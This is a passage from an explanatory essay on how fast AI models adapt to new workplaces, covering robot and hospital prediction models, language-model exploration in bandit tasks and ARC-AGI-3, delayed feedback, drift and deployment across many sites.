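The table's last five rows cover variation between sites, and most of them show large gains from very little data. This counts against the claim that any learner must spend a long time at each site. But in all five, the researchers chose the differences in advance, and in most cases they also designed the method to handle that kind of difference.

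### From a quick start to unattended work

More local data still helps a lot with new tasks. Skild gave the model that follows written instructions between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations of tasks it had never seen. It needed about 380 to match the 66% that the video model reached with one, but with 2,000 it reached 86%. A customer who can accept 66% might save several days of data collection, but one who needs 86% would still have to do it.

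When a robot's body changes, knowing more about the change soon stops helping. Zhang and colleagues gave one model the exact strength, offset and delay of the robot's altered body. It succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% when RoboAda inferred these values and 29.2% with no correction. RoboAda therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that exact knowledge provided, but the robot still failed more than a fifth of the time. Part of the reason is that a weakened robot can't always make the planned movement.

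Real sites also differ in several ways at once. In another set of simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues combined hidden changes to the robot's body with other changes, such as to the camera, the lighting, the objects and the wording of the instruction. RoboAda raised average success from 21% to 52%, but the robot still failed nearly half the time.

For comparison, Generalist says its earlier model, GEN-1, could exceed 99% on a task after further training. If a robot opens 200 jars a shift, a success rate of 59% means 82 failures, 83% means 34, and 99% means two. Retrying can make up for many of these failures. A robot that succeeds 83% of the time, detects its failures and gets three independent attempts will succeed 99.5% of the time. Retrying might work well for a zip, but not for a jar that breaks on the first attempt. The attempts also may not be independent, because a robot that reaches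 3 cm too far to the left after somebody moves its camera will probably do so every time.

Robot tests are usually too small to show whether a robot has reached this level. *RoboArena* (2025) describes 17 tasks and 44 attempts per model as representative. By the rule of three, even 44 successes in a row would only show that the failure rate is probably below about 7%, and showing that it is probably below 1% would take about 300. The T1's five successes in five attempts with the laundry basket are compatible with a failure rate of over 40%.

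Independent checks are also scarce. The figures for GEN-1.5 and S1 come from the companies that made them. *RoboArena* proposes comparing models across many different settings. In 2025, its makers knew of seven publicly available models for its standard robot setup that had worked in new environments without adaptation. According to *AutoEval* (2025), laboratories find it hard to check one another's results because robot models are so sensitive to lighting, camera angle and the type of robot that one laboratory can't accurately recreate another's setup, even with the same objects and hardware.

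Each laboratory is therefore a separate site, and models that adapted to new sites reliably from little data would greatly reduce this problem. A direct test would be to put one robot model in twenty workplaces that were not in its training data, give it five minutes of local data at each, and count how many of several hundred attempts it completed without help.

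## What happens when a medical model changes hospital?

Researchers have run a version of this test in hospitals. They take a model that predicts illness from patients' records, run it at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, and count its mistakes. Most of these models are far simpler than a large language model. But hospitals record both the information a model would have used and what then happened to the patient, so the errors caused by moving a model are easier to measure there than in a factory or a home.

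The same illness can look different in two hospitals' data. One hospital may treat older patients, or more people with cancer. Its scanners may produce brighter images, and its laboratory may report slightly higher values for the same blood sample. Its staff may use different billing codes for the same condition or order tests more freely. They may also give antibiotics sooner, so that fewer patients who arrive looking ill get worse. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (2026) points out that a model trained on health records therefore reflects the diseases, guidelines and treatment pathways of the place that produced them.

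### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors who suspect it often order a blood test for lactate. Suppose that at hospital A, 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order the test for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. A model that uses only whether a patient had the test will estimate the risk of sepsis at 47% for those who did (80 of 170) and 2.4% for those who didn't (20 of 830).

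Sepsis is as common at Hospital B as at Hospital A, but B runs the test on every patient at admission. The model therefore gives every patient the same 47% risk, when the true average is 10%. At A, it had learned to use the test as a sign that a doctor was worried, which doesn't work when everyone is tested.

The usual score for these models is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the illness above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. This model scores 0.85 at A and 0.5 at B. Even at A, it is less useful than you would expect from its score, because doctors already suspect the illness in most of the patients it flags.

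### The Epic sepsis model

Something similar happened with a real product, a sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's software. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

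In 2021, Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there from 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have needed to examine eight patients to find one case.

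Singh gave two reasons in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and even departments use differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh's team used a clinical definition of sepsis and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted.

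Part of the drop to 0.63 therefore comes from a stricter test and would have appeared at Epic's own development sites too. But performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several conditions at once.

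Epic responded to the Michigan results by saying that doctors and nurses could reduce false alarms by using a higher alert threshold. That's true, but the model would then have missed even more cases.

### Three ways to move a COVID-19 model

In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) measured how much local adjustment can restore a model's performance at a new hospital. They trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from vital signs and routine blood tests, using records from four groups of English hospitals. They tested each group's model at the other three groups in three versions: unchanged, with a new threshold set on local patients, and fine-tuned on local patients. They set every model to catch 85% of infected patients (a sensitivity of 85%).

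| Tested at | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 86% | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

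The unchanged models still ranked patients nearly as well as local ones did, but their thresholds were wrong for the new hospitals. At Portsmouth, their sensitivity was 18 percentage points below the intended level. A new threshold recovered 12 of those points and fine-tuning recovered 13. Of the 384 infected patients in Portsmouth's test data, an unchanged model would miss about 126, a model with a new threshold about 80 and a fine-tuned model about 76. At Birmingham, either remedy made up the whole shortfall.

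A lower threshold catches more cases partly by raising more false alarms, and it can't improve the AUROC because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. Fine-tuning closed about 60% of the AUROC gap between the unchanged model and one trained locally at Oxford and Portsmouth, and 30% at Birmingham. Bedfordshire had no gap to close, probably because it had only 1,177 patients to train a local model on.

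Yang and colleagues set the threshold using 30 confirmed infections at Bedfordshire, 93 at Birmingham, 145 at Oxford and 439 at Portsmouth, along with many more uninfected patients. Fine-tuning used roughly 70, 220, 420 and 1,030 infections respectively. They didn't look for the smallest number that would work. Thirty is probably too few, since a threshold that catches 85% of 30 cases may catch anywhere from about 70% to 95% of future ones.

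Yang and colleagues also trained one model on all four groups together. Its AUROC was lower than the average for the unchanged outside models at three of the four groups, even though each of those models had been trained on a single group. Four groups may be too few. Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer needed thousands of different training functions before it handled new ones well.

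### Does broader pretraining reduce the local data needed?

A larger model can start from far more data. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) used a model that Stanford Medicine had pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients. It was trained to predict the next entry in each record, which doesn't require anyone to label the patients. The researchers moved it to a children's hospital in Toronto and a general hospital in Boston, and fitted a simple classifier on top for each of eight outcomes, such as death in hospital, a long stay or an abnormal blood result.

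Guo and colleagues compared the Stanford model with gradient boosting models trained only on local patients. Gradient boosting is a standard method that combines many small decision trees. With all the labelled local data, the Stanford model had an average AUROC of 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston, compared with 0.855 and 0.807 for gradient boosting. These differences could have been due to chance. Guo and colleagues then continued the pretraining on each hospital's unlabelled records, which raised the Stanford model's average AUROC to 0.901 in Toronto and 0.848 in Boston. These gains were statistically significant.

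After that step, the model needed on average only 128 labelled patients per outcome, less than 1% of the labelled data, to match gradient boosting trained on all of it. This is strong evidence for the reply to the optimist, especially as half the patients in Toronto were 7 or younger. The Stanford model also didn't recognise many of the local codes. In Toronto it processed about half as many entries per record as a model trained there from scratch.

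However, 64 of those 128 patients must have had the outcome being predicted. About one in 175 of the Toronto patients died in hospital, so collecting 64 deaths takes about 11,000 admissions. A hospital with long archives can find these cases quickly, but a new one may have to wait years for them. Gradient boosting trained on all the local data also remained the best method for predicting long stays at both hospitals, perhaps because length of stay depends so much on local practice.

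In August 2026, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, which used 122,251 intensive-care stays from health systems in Chicago and Boston to predict 12 outcomes. When they moved a pretrained model to another system, its AUROC fell by 0.025 on average, from 0.810 to 0.785. The AUROC of gradient boosting fell by 0.079. The comparison probably favours the pretrained models, because the final classifier for each outcome appears to have used labelled patients from the receiving hospital, whereas gradient boosting used none.

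Burkhart and colleagues also asked when a hospital should stop relying on other hospitals' data. A model trained at the other two systems generally beat a local one while local data were scarce, but the local model caught up after roughly 3,000 patients. Beyond that, other hospitals' records added little, and pooling data from all three systems raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816.

Results from other intensive-care datasets are similar. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a pretrained model that needed only 30% of the local training data to beat a model trained from scratch on all of it. The exception was eICU, a dataset that already pools data from many hospitals.

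These figures exclude the work of making two hospitals' records compatible. Clinical experts matched the codes by hand for Burkhart and colleagues, and automatic methods can do substantially worse. Language models may be able to do this work instead. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) converts every record to text and uses a language model to make the wording consistent across languages. Its model didn't need matched features, but it still needed labelled patients from the new hospital. After fine-tuning on 10% of that hospital's training data, it did about as well on average as a system that depends on matched features.

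### Putting the new hospital's patients in the context

A model called TabPFN learns in context from tables, so it doesn't need fine-tuning. A hospital gives it a table of past patients with their outcomes, adds a row for a new patient, and gets a prediction. Moving the model to another hospital can be as simple as swapping the table. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* (2026), which describes a breathing-support tool built on TabPFN, explains that the model learned to predict this way from thousands of artificial tasks. *TabPFN* (2025) interprets the model's predictions as approximately Bayesian, like the weighted average over possible tasks described earlier.

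TabPFN seems to work best when the table is small, as it usually is at a new site. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the latest version, TabPFN-3, slightly outperformed the gradient boosting program XGBoost on a small diabetes dataset (AUROC 0.842 against 0.828) but did worse on MIMIC, a large collection of records from the Boston hospital (0.792 against 0.819). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title.

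TabPFN still performs worse at a new hospital if the examples in its context come from somewhere else. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.964 on held-out patients from the original data, 0.925 on later patients and 0.858 at a different hospital in Wuhan. The samples were small, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. In-context learning removes nearly all the computing and engineering needed to adapt the model to a new hospital. The Wuhan hospital could put its own patients' records into the context within minutes, but only after somebody had diagnosed those patients.

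### What the records reveal before any outcomes

Many differences between hospitals can be seen without knowing patients' outcomes. A day of hospital B's records would show that every patient had a lactate test, compared with 17% at A, so the model's main clue, whether a patient had the test, no longer distinguishes one patient from another. Differences in ages and units, unfamiliar codes and missing tests are just as easy to spot.

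Some of these differences can even be corrected immediately. Yang and colleagues rescaled each blood test using the average and spread at the hospital where they were testing the model:

rescaled value = (reading − local average) / local standard deviation

If one laboratory's analyser always reads 10% high, the formula cancels the error. The "unchanged" models had therefore already adapted a little to each hospital, without using any outcomes. But the formula also cancels real differences, such as higher readings from sicker patients. Nobody can tell from the records alone which explanation is right. Sending the same blood samples to both laboratories would show within a day whether the analysers disagree.

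Software can also compare groups of patients and flag those that were rare or absent at the training hospital. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes this, but warns that it does not replace testing the model at the new hospital. The model's predictions for a flagged group may be right or wrong.

Only outcomes can show whether the same readings carry the same risk at another hospital. The records may show at once that one hospital gives antibiotics two hours sooner than another, but not how many fewer patients deteriorate as a result. For COVID-19, the laboratory result arrived about seven hours after the model's prediction, according to *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (2024), whereas a readmission within 30 days takes up to 30 days to observe. Even when results arrive quickly, enough people have to fall ill, and Birmingham's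 data contained 439 infections from eleven months.

A hospital can avoid most of this waiting if its archives contain reliable outcomes. Archives don't help with a new disease, and they can be misleading if the only outcomes they contain are billing codes.

### How long it takes to check the adapted model

Each hospital trains Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, on its own past patients. The model uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. All four systems had tuned the new model locally, so nobody knows how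 much of the improvement came from the tuning and how much from the better definition and method.

The hospitals still differed after the tuning. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, a problem that a faster laboratory might fix but more training wouldn't. At Emory, 10% of sepsis patients met the definition in that hour before a count was available, and at Michigan 30% did.

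Wong and colleagues collected data for two months at Emory, four at Michigan, about a year at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 17 months in Oregon. A hospital may need less time. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points requires about 370 cases of sepsis, which would take about a month to collect at Michigan and eleven weeks at MetroHealth, at the rates in the study. A small hospital with one case a week would need seven years, no matter how quickly the model adapted.

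A model's alerts can also distort the check. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can be counted as correct even if the patient didn't have sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small. Hiding the new model's alerts from staff would avoid the problem, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts to care for patients and couldn't switch them off for a trial.

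## Which site differences resist quick adaptation?

A small hospital may wait years to check a sepsis model, and adaptation can also be slow in factories, offices and homes. An AI may never try the action that would reveal a difference, or nobody may record its cause. Some problems appear only once people start using a machine. Results can take weeks to arrive, and by then the site may have changed.

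### Differences that appear only when somebody looks

Suppose the valves at the second bottling plant would fill more accurately at a pressure nobody there has used. Ten years of logs contain no readings at that pressure, so the AI has to try it to learn that it works better.

The simplest test of whether a model tries things is the multi-armed bandit, a game with several buttons that each give a reward with their own fixed probability. The player sees only the result of the button it presses. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their harder version, the best of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%.

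A few presses don't reliably identify the best button in this game. Consider a player who presses each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far. The best button has a 40% chance of paying nothing on its first press, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four pays. Both happen in about 35% of games. The player then never returns to the best button, because its average is zero and the average of a button that has paid can't fall to zero. Telling a 60% button from a 40% one with reasonable confidence takes about 50 presses of each.

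GPT-4 did something similar when given a basic prompt. In more than 60% of 500-round games, it pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that exploring was worthwhile, let it reason before answering, and supplied a precomputed average for each button. The same setup failed without the averages. Such averages would be hard to prepare at a plant, because conditions rarely repeat closely enough to average over.

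Those models are long out of date, but some later ones showed the same weakness. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models up to GPT-5 a fixed number of queries to find the best value in a hidden landscape. In one game, some branches of a tree give good rewards at first and then hardly improve, while others start low and lead to the highest rewards. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum, while a few lines of code that favoured good branches but sometimes tried others reached 94%. GPT-5 scored closer to such simple rules in the other two games.

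Splitting the same number of queries among several separate attempts and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help a player that already searches as well as possible, so the models were probably settling on an answer too early. A plant could do the same by having several copies of an AI investigate a fault without seeing one another's notes.

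Names can make the problem worse. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explore less when options have suggestive labels, which helps when the labels are right but hurts badly when they mislead. In an old factory, for example, a pipe labeled "steam" may have carried cold water for years. Training can also discourage exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore with no task to do. Training the small open model Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced the share of checkpoints it found from 28.5% to 18.8%.

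Even a model that explores may not weigh its evidence correctly. Thompson sampling, a well-established Bayesian method, randomly draws one set of payout rates, favoring sets that fit the results so far, and presses the button that would be best under that set. It therefore still sometimes presses buttons that have been tried only a few times. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, trained transformers to play bandits in context and tested whether they carry out this kind of Bayesian sampling correctly.

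The order of past results shouldn't matter to such a player. It also shouldn't expect further results to make it favour a button more, on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to favour the button. The transformers failed every test of the first condition and nearly every test of the second, yet in some games one of them did about as well as Thompson sampling. With 5,000 trials per test, Chen and colleagues could detect small departures, so the failures needn't be serious in practice. But they mean that good results at a site don't show that an AI is weighing its evidence soundly, and it might make a different decision if the entries in the same fault log came in a different order.

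### How well do the newest models explore?

The newest models explore far better, at least in puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of such games that the Foundation released in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and comes with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation included only games that at least two of them solved completely.

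The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (actions a typical successful person needs / actions the AI needs)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, so trying things blindly earns almost nothing.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored up to 99.9%. In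 that setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Some of the earlier weakness came from forgetting, which makes a player repeat what it has already tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

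However, exploring is much easier in these games than in a workplace. Nothing changes until the player acts, and thinking doesn't count as an action. Many mistakes waste only a few moves, because the player can undo them or restart the level. As ARC Prize points out, the rules are also deterministic. One press is therefore usually enough to learn what a key does in a given position, whereas one noisy batch at the dye works reveals very little. The designers made sure people can solve each game in about 20 minutes.

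Astra's results suggest that working out the rules of an unfamiliar system may soon no longer be the main difficulty. At a plant, each trial would still take time or break bottles. A capable AI can reduce these losses by choosing where to experiment. To find the best filling pressure, for example, it could run the line with water during cleaning, use the syrup's thickness to work out how the results would differ for syrup, and then test two or three promising pressures on a single valve.

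### Causes that nobody has measured

For *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (1999), John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek gave the same six behavioural tests to the same strains of mice in Portland, Albany and Edmonton. They used the same equipment and procedures and matched the animals' living conditions as closely as they could, but the mice still behaved differently from one laboratory to another. For some tests, even the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory. The experimenter in Edmonton was allergic to mice and wore a respirator, but nobody knows whether that affected the results.

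An AI can adapt to a site difference even if its cause hasn't been measured. If mice in Edmonton were always 10% more active than mice elsewhere, a modest number of local measurements would reveal it, and the AI could adjust its predictions. Adapting is harder when the right adjustment varies from strain to strain. A laboratory with eight strains and six tests could need 48 adjustments instead of six, and measuring one wouldn't determine the others. An adjustment could also stop working without warning. If the mice were reacting to the experimenter's respirator, their behaviour would change on the day a different experimenter took over, and the records might not show why.

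More sensors would help, since a camera records a respirator even if nobody thinks it matters. But with only three laboratories, many irrelevant differences can look like the cause. Three laboratories can be ranked in six orders, so if sensors recorded 1,000 things unrelated to the mice, about 167 of them would by chance rank the laboratories in the same order as the mice's activity.

To narrow these down, the AI could suggest that the experimenters trade places for a few weeks. If the difference moved with them, it would involve the people or how they handle the mice. If it stayed, the AI could look at the building, the food and the water. As at the dye works, one well-chosen swap would be more informative than years of routine records. A more capable AI might think of the right swap sooner, but somebody would still have to carry it out and test enough mice afterwards.

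### Problems that only use brings out

*How Learning by Doing Is Done* (Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre, 1995) examines 27 problems found after two new types of machine went into use in electronics manufacturing. One machine used a camera to find metal pads on circuit boards. It worked well in the developers' laboratory on sample boards from the factory, but sometimes failed in the factory. The failures involved light yellow boards, because the camera couldn't see the pads clearly against that color.

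The factory's staff knew their boards varied in colour. They hadn't mentioned it because they didn't know the developers would be interested, and the samples they sent happened to be green. Another twenty samples from the same delivery wouldn't have helped. A few observations are enough only if they cover the conditions that matter, and here neither side knew which conditions those were.

A capable AI might well have avoided this problem. It would know that the camera relies on contrast, so it could ask what colours the boards come in or look through old purchase orders. It would have to think of that question among hundreds of others, about things such as the boards' thickness, the humidity and the flicker of the lamps. But an AI can work through a much longer list than a busy engineer, and check most of it against the records without taking up anyone's time.

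Other problems in the study arose because people changed how they worked after the machines arrived. An operator who discovers that a machine can handle larger boards may start giving it those too. The AI can't learn about this change on the first day, because no record of it exists and the operator hasn't thought of it yet. The AI could limit the damage by comparing each board with those it has seen before and pausing when one is unusually large. A surprise might then cause a minute's delay instead of a ruined batch. But the surprises wouldn't come any sooner, so the AI might still be encountering new ones in its second year.

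### Late results and costly trials

Builders usually judge the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, because it takes weeks to harden. Suppose an AI takes over the recipes at a factory that makes concrete beams. Cement is expensive, so the AI has to find the recipe that uses the least cement but still makes strong enough beams with the local sand and gravel. It has 15 leaner recipes to choose from, and using less cement always makes the beam weaker.

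If the AI tried one recipe at a time, each slightly leaner than the last, it could need 15 rounds of 28 days, or 420 days. It would need fewer rounds if it started in the middle and halved the range each time. Testing several recipes in one round would be faster still, but it would use more beams. Suppose each test beam costs $5,000 and ends up as scrap.

| Recipes per round | Rounds | Days | Beams | Cost |
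|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 112 | 4 | $20,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 56 | 6 | $30,000 |
| 15 | 1 | 28 | 15 | $75,000 |

The factory can therefore pay to get an answer sooner, but not in less than 28 days. A more capable AI could reach that limit for less money, but it couldn't shorten the wait. If it knew enough about sand and gravel to narrow the possible answers to four, it could tell them apart in one round with three beams, for $15,000.

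To get an answer sooner, the AI needs an early sign of the final result. Ordinary concrete typically reaches about two thirds of its 28-day strength within a week, so the AI could make a provisional choice after seven days and confirm it three weeks later. Some kinds of gravel react with cement and crack the concrete only after several years. Laboratories test for this reaction by keeping small bars of mortar in a hot alkaline solution for about two weeks, but the test passes some gravels that later crack concrete and rejects some that would have been fine.

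Other trials, such as Patel's example of a court case, can't be done on a small scale or quickly. A model can read about thousands of other cases, but it gets only one result for this particular judge and client, perhaps two years later.

### Sites that change

The calculation for the dye works assumed that its true average yield stays the same. If the average drifts, each new batch adds some information while older batches become less relevant. Eventually the two effects balance and the error stops falling. As long as the drift is slow compared with the noise, the error settles at roughly

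E = √(S × D)

S is the noise in one batch, as before, and D is how far the true average typically moves between batches. Here the noise is 10 points and the drift is 0.2 points a week, which adds up to about 1.4 points over a year. A learner that sees one batch a week can't reduce its error below about 1.4 points, so it would never reach the target of 1 point. The moisture corrections, which halved the noise, would lower the limit to almost exactly 1 point.

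A sudden change is worse, because it makes the old data misleading. Suppose the works has averaged an 80% yield over 75 batches when a new reactor reduces the true average to 74%. After another 25 batches, a learner that averages all the data will estimate the yield at about 78.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. If it used only the new batches, it would typically be off by 2 points. But first it has to notice the change, and with this much noise it needs about 11 batches to distinguish a 6-point fall clearly from bad luck. A maintenance log entry recording the new reactor would save it most of that time.

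Old examples can also keep affecting a real model's predictions after the task has changed. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, using the same approach as Garg and colleagues. They gave the models up to 20 examples of one kind of function, followed by up to 20 of the other. Error on the new function tended to increase with the number of old examples. New examples reduced the error, but each reduced it by less than the one before.

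Recovery depended heavily on the order of training. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the context switched to quadratic functions, but did noticeably worse in the other direction. Models trained on a random mixture recovered least. No model was trained on sequences that contained a switch, and Rød and colleagues warn against applying their figures to large language models. They also describe an earlier study of a chat model, Vicuna-13B, whose accuracy fell from 100% with one short story in its context to about 75% with eight. Dropping the oldest stories stabilised its performance, but summarising them didn't prevent the decline.

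Old information can become useful again when earlier conditions return, as Run and Ding (2026) note in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of models that adapt through their context while their surroundings change. So when April comes, the AI at the bottling plant should keep its notes on cold syrup and record when each note applies, such as "below 10 °C" or "until somebody replaces valve 3". Run and Ding also argue that a good average score doesn't show whether a model can cope with change, and that tests should measure how quickly it recovers after a change.

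Sometimes the AI itself causes the change. The honking taxis in the parking lot were reacting to one another, and a sepsis alert can prompt treatment that is later counted as evidence that the alert was correct. Suppose an AI that buys raw material for a factory always pays more when stocks are low. After a few months, suppliers might notice and start delivering late. The factory's old records wouldn't show this behavior, because the previous buyer never gave suppliers a reason to delay.

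A capable AI could anticipate some of these reactions by working out how each supplier could profit from a rule, and then choose one that is harder to exploit. It could also try a new rule on one supplier before applying it to the rest. But suppliers can be slow to react, and a two-week trial may miss a habit that takes three months to form.

### Can chaos keep a site unpredictable?

Some events at a site remain unpredictable even to a learner that understands it perfectly. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. The length of a useful forecast is then roughly

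forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023, AI Impacts) argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on how well even unlimited intelligence can do some tasks. They note that after about ten days, a guess based on a location's past climate is more accurate than a weather simulation. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements that are a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. Better instruments can remove some of the uncertainty, but thermal noise and quantum effects will always leave some.

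Chaos limits an engineer who has spent 30 years at a plant just as much as an AI on its first day, so it doesn't make the AI slower to reach her level. Many jobs also don't need long forecasts. Nobody can predict exactly how the syrup in a tank will swirl a minute from now, but the right valve settings depend mainly on the average flow, and a controller that measures the flow every second can correct small errors as they arise. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events aren't.

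Chaos is a bigger obstacle when the statistics themselves change unpredictably, because a learner then has to keep updating what it knows. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they say the question is partly unsolved. If they're right, the AI might study the plant's biggest customer for years and still not know how he will react to a late delivery.

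### Getting the answer sooner

Many of the waits described here depend on the method used to get the answer, and a capable AI could often find a faster one, such as simulation. In an additional test of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize let the model write and run its own programs while it played. ARC Prize found that in a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to model the guards' patrols, and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. An AI might build a similar model of a bottling line from the plant's drawings and logs, then try thousands of settings overnight without breaking any bottles.

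But the games have exact rules, unlike a plant. A simulation includes only the causes that someone has built into it. The camera on the circuit-board machine would have worked perfectly in a simulation where every board was green. The AI would have to keep comparing its simulation with the real line and investigate any persistent error. This would work best for familiar physics, such as the flow of liquids, and much less well for predicting how suppliers respond to a new buyer.

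A better-informed learner can also avoid waiting for an event to happen naturally. At the bottling plant, the copy that starts work in June has never seen a cold morning there. It could ask the technicians whether anything goes wrong in winter, and they might tell it about the syrup within a minute. If they had never made the connection, it could ask one of them to put a bucket of syrup in a refrigerator and measure how slowly it flows at 5 °C. With a temperature sensor on the tank, the AI could then correct the valves on the first cold morning, before any bottles were underfilled. This test wouldn't show whether the rubber seals in the valves also stiffen in the cold, so the plant would have to chill a valve as well, or wait until November, to find out.

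## If one site is quick, are a thousand cheap?

An AI might test a bucket of syrup in an afternoon, but a company with a thousand plants needs answers for all of them. How long that takes depends on whether the plants can be tested at the same time.

If each of 1,000 dye works needs 75 days of local batches, as in the earlier calculation, the total is 75,000 days of learning, whether humans or AI do it. Twenty teams of human experts, each finishing one works before starting the next, would need 50 rounds of 75 days, or 3,750 days. An AI can have a copy at every works at the same time, so it would need only 75 days.

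| Approach | Rounds | Time to finish | Sites exposed to a fault that appears in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 expert teams, one site after another | 50 | 10.3 years | 20 |
| AI copies at 10 sites, then 100, then 890 | 3 | 225 days | 10 |
| AI copies at all 1,000 sites | 1 | 75 days | 1,000 |

The optimist's argument therefore has to rest on the delay at each site, not on the number of sites. If each site makes only one batch a week, all thousand take 75 weeks, and extra copies don't help.

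Other costs do grow with the number of sites. If each concrete factory scraps three $5,000 beams to choose its recipe, a thousand factories scrap $15 million worth of beams, though still within 28 days. An AI that works through robots also needs somebody to build and deliver them.

Even if the copies start at every site at once, they can learn from other sites by sharing results as they go. One batch from each of 1,000 works is enough to estimate the average yield across all of them to within about 0.3 percentage points, so by the second day every copy has nearly as good an estimate of that average as it would if others had already studied dye works for years.

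The main drawback is that copies share their faults. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because its software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. In November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). A software update can also deliver a fix to every car, but the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

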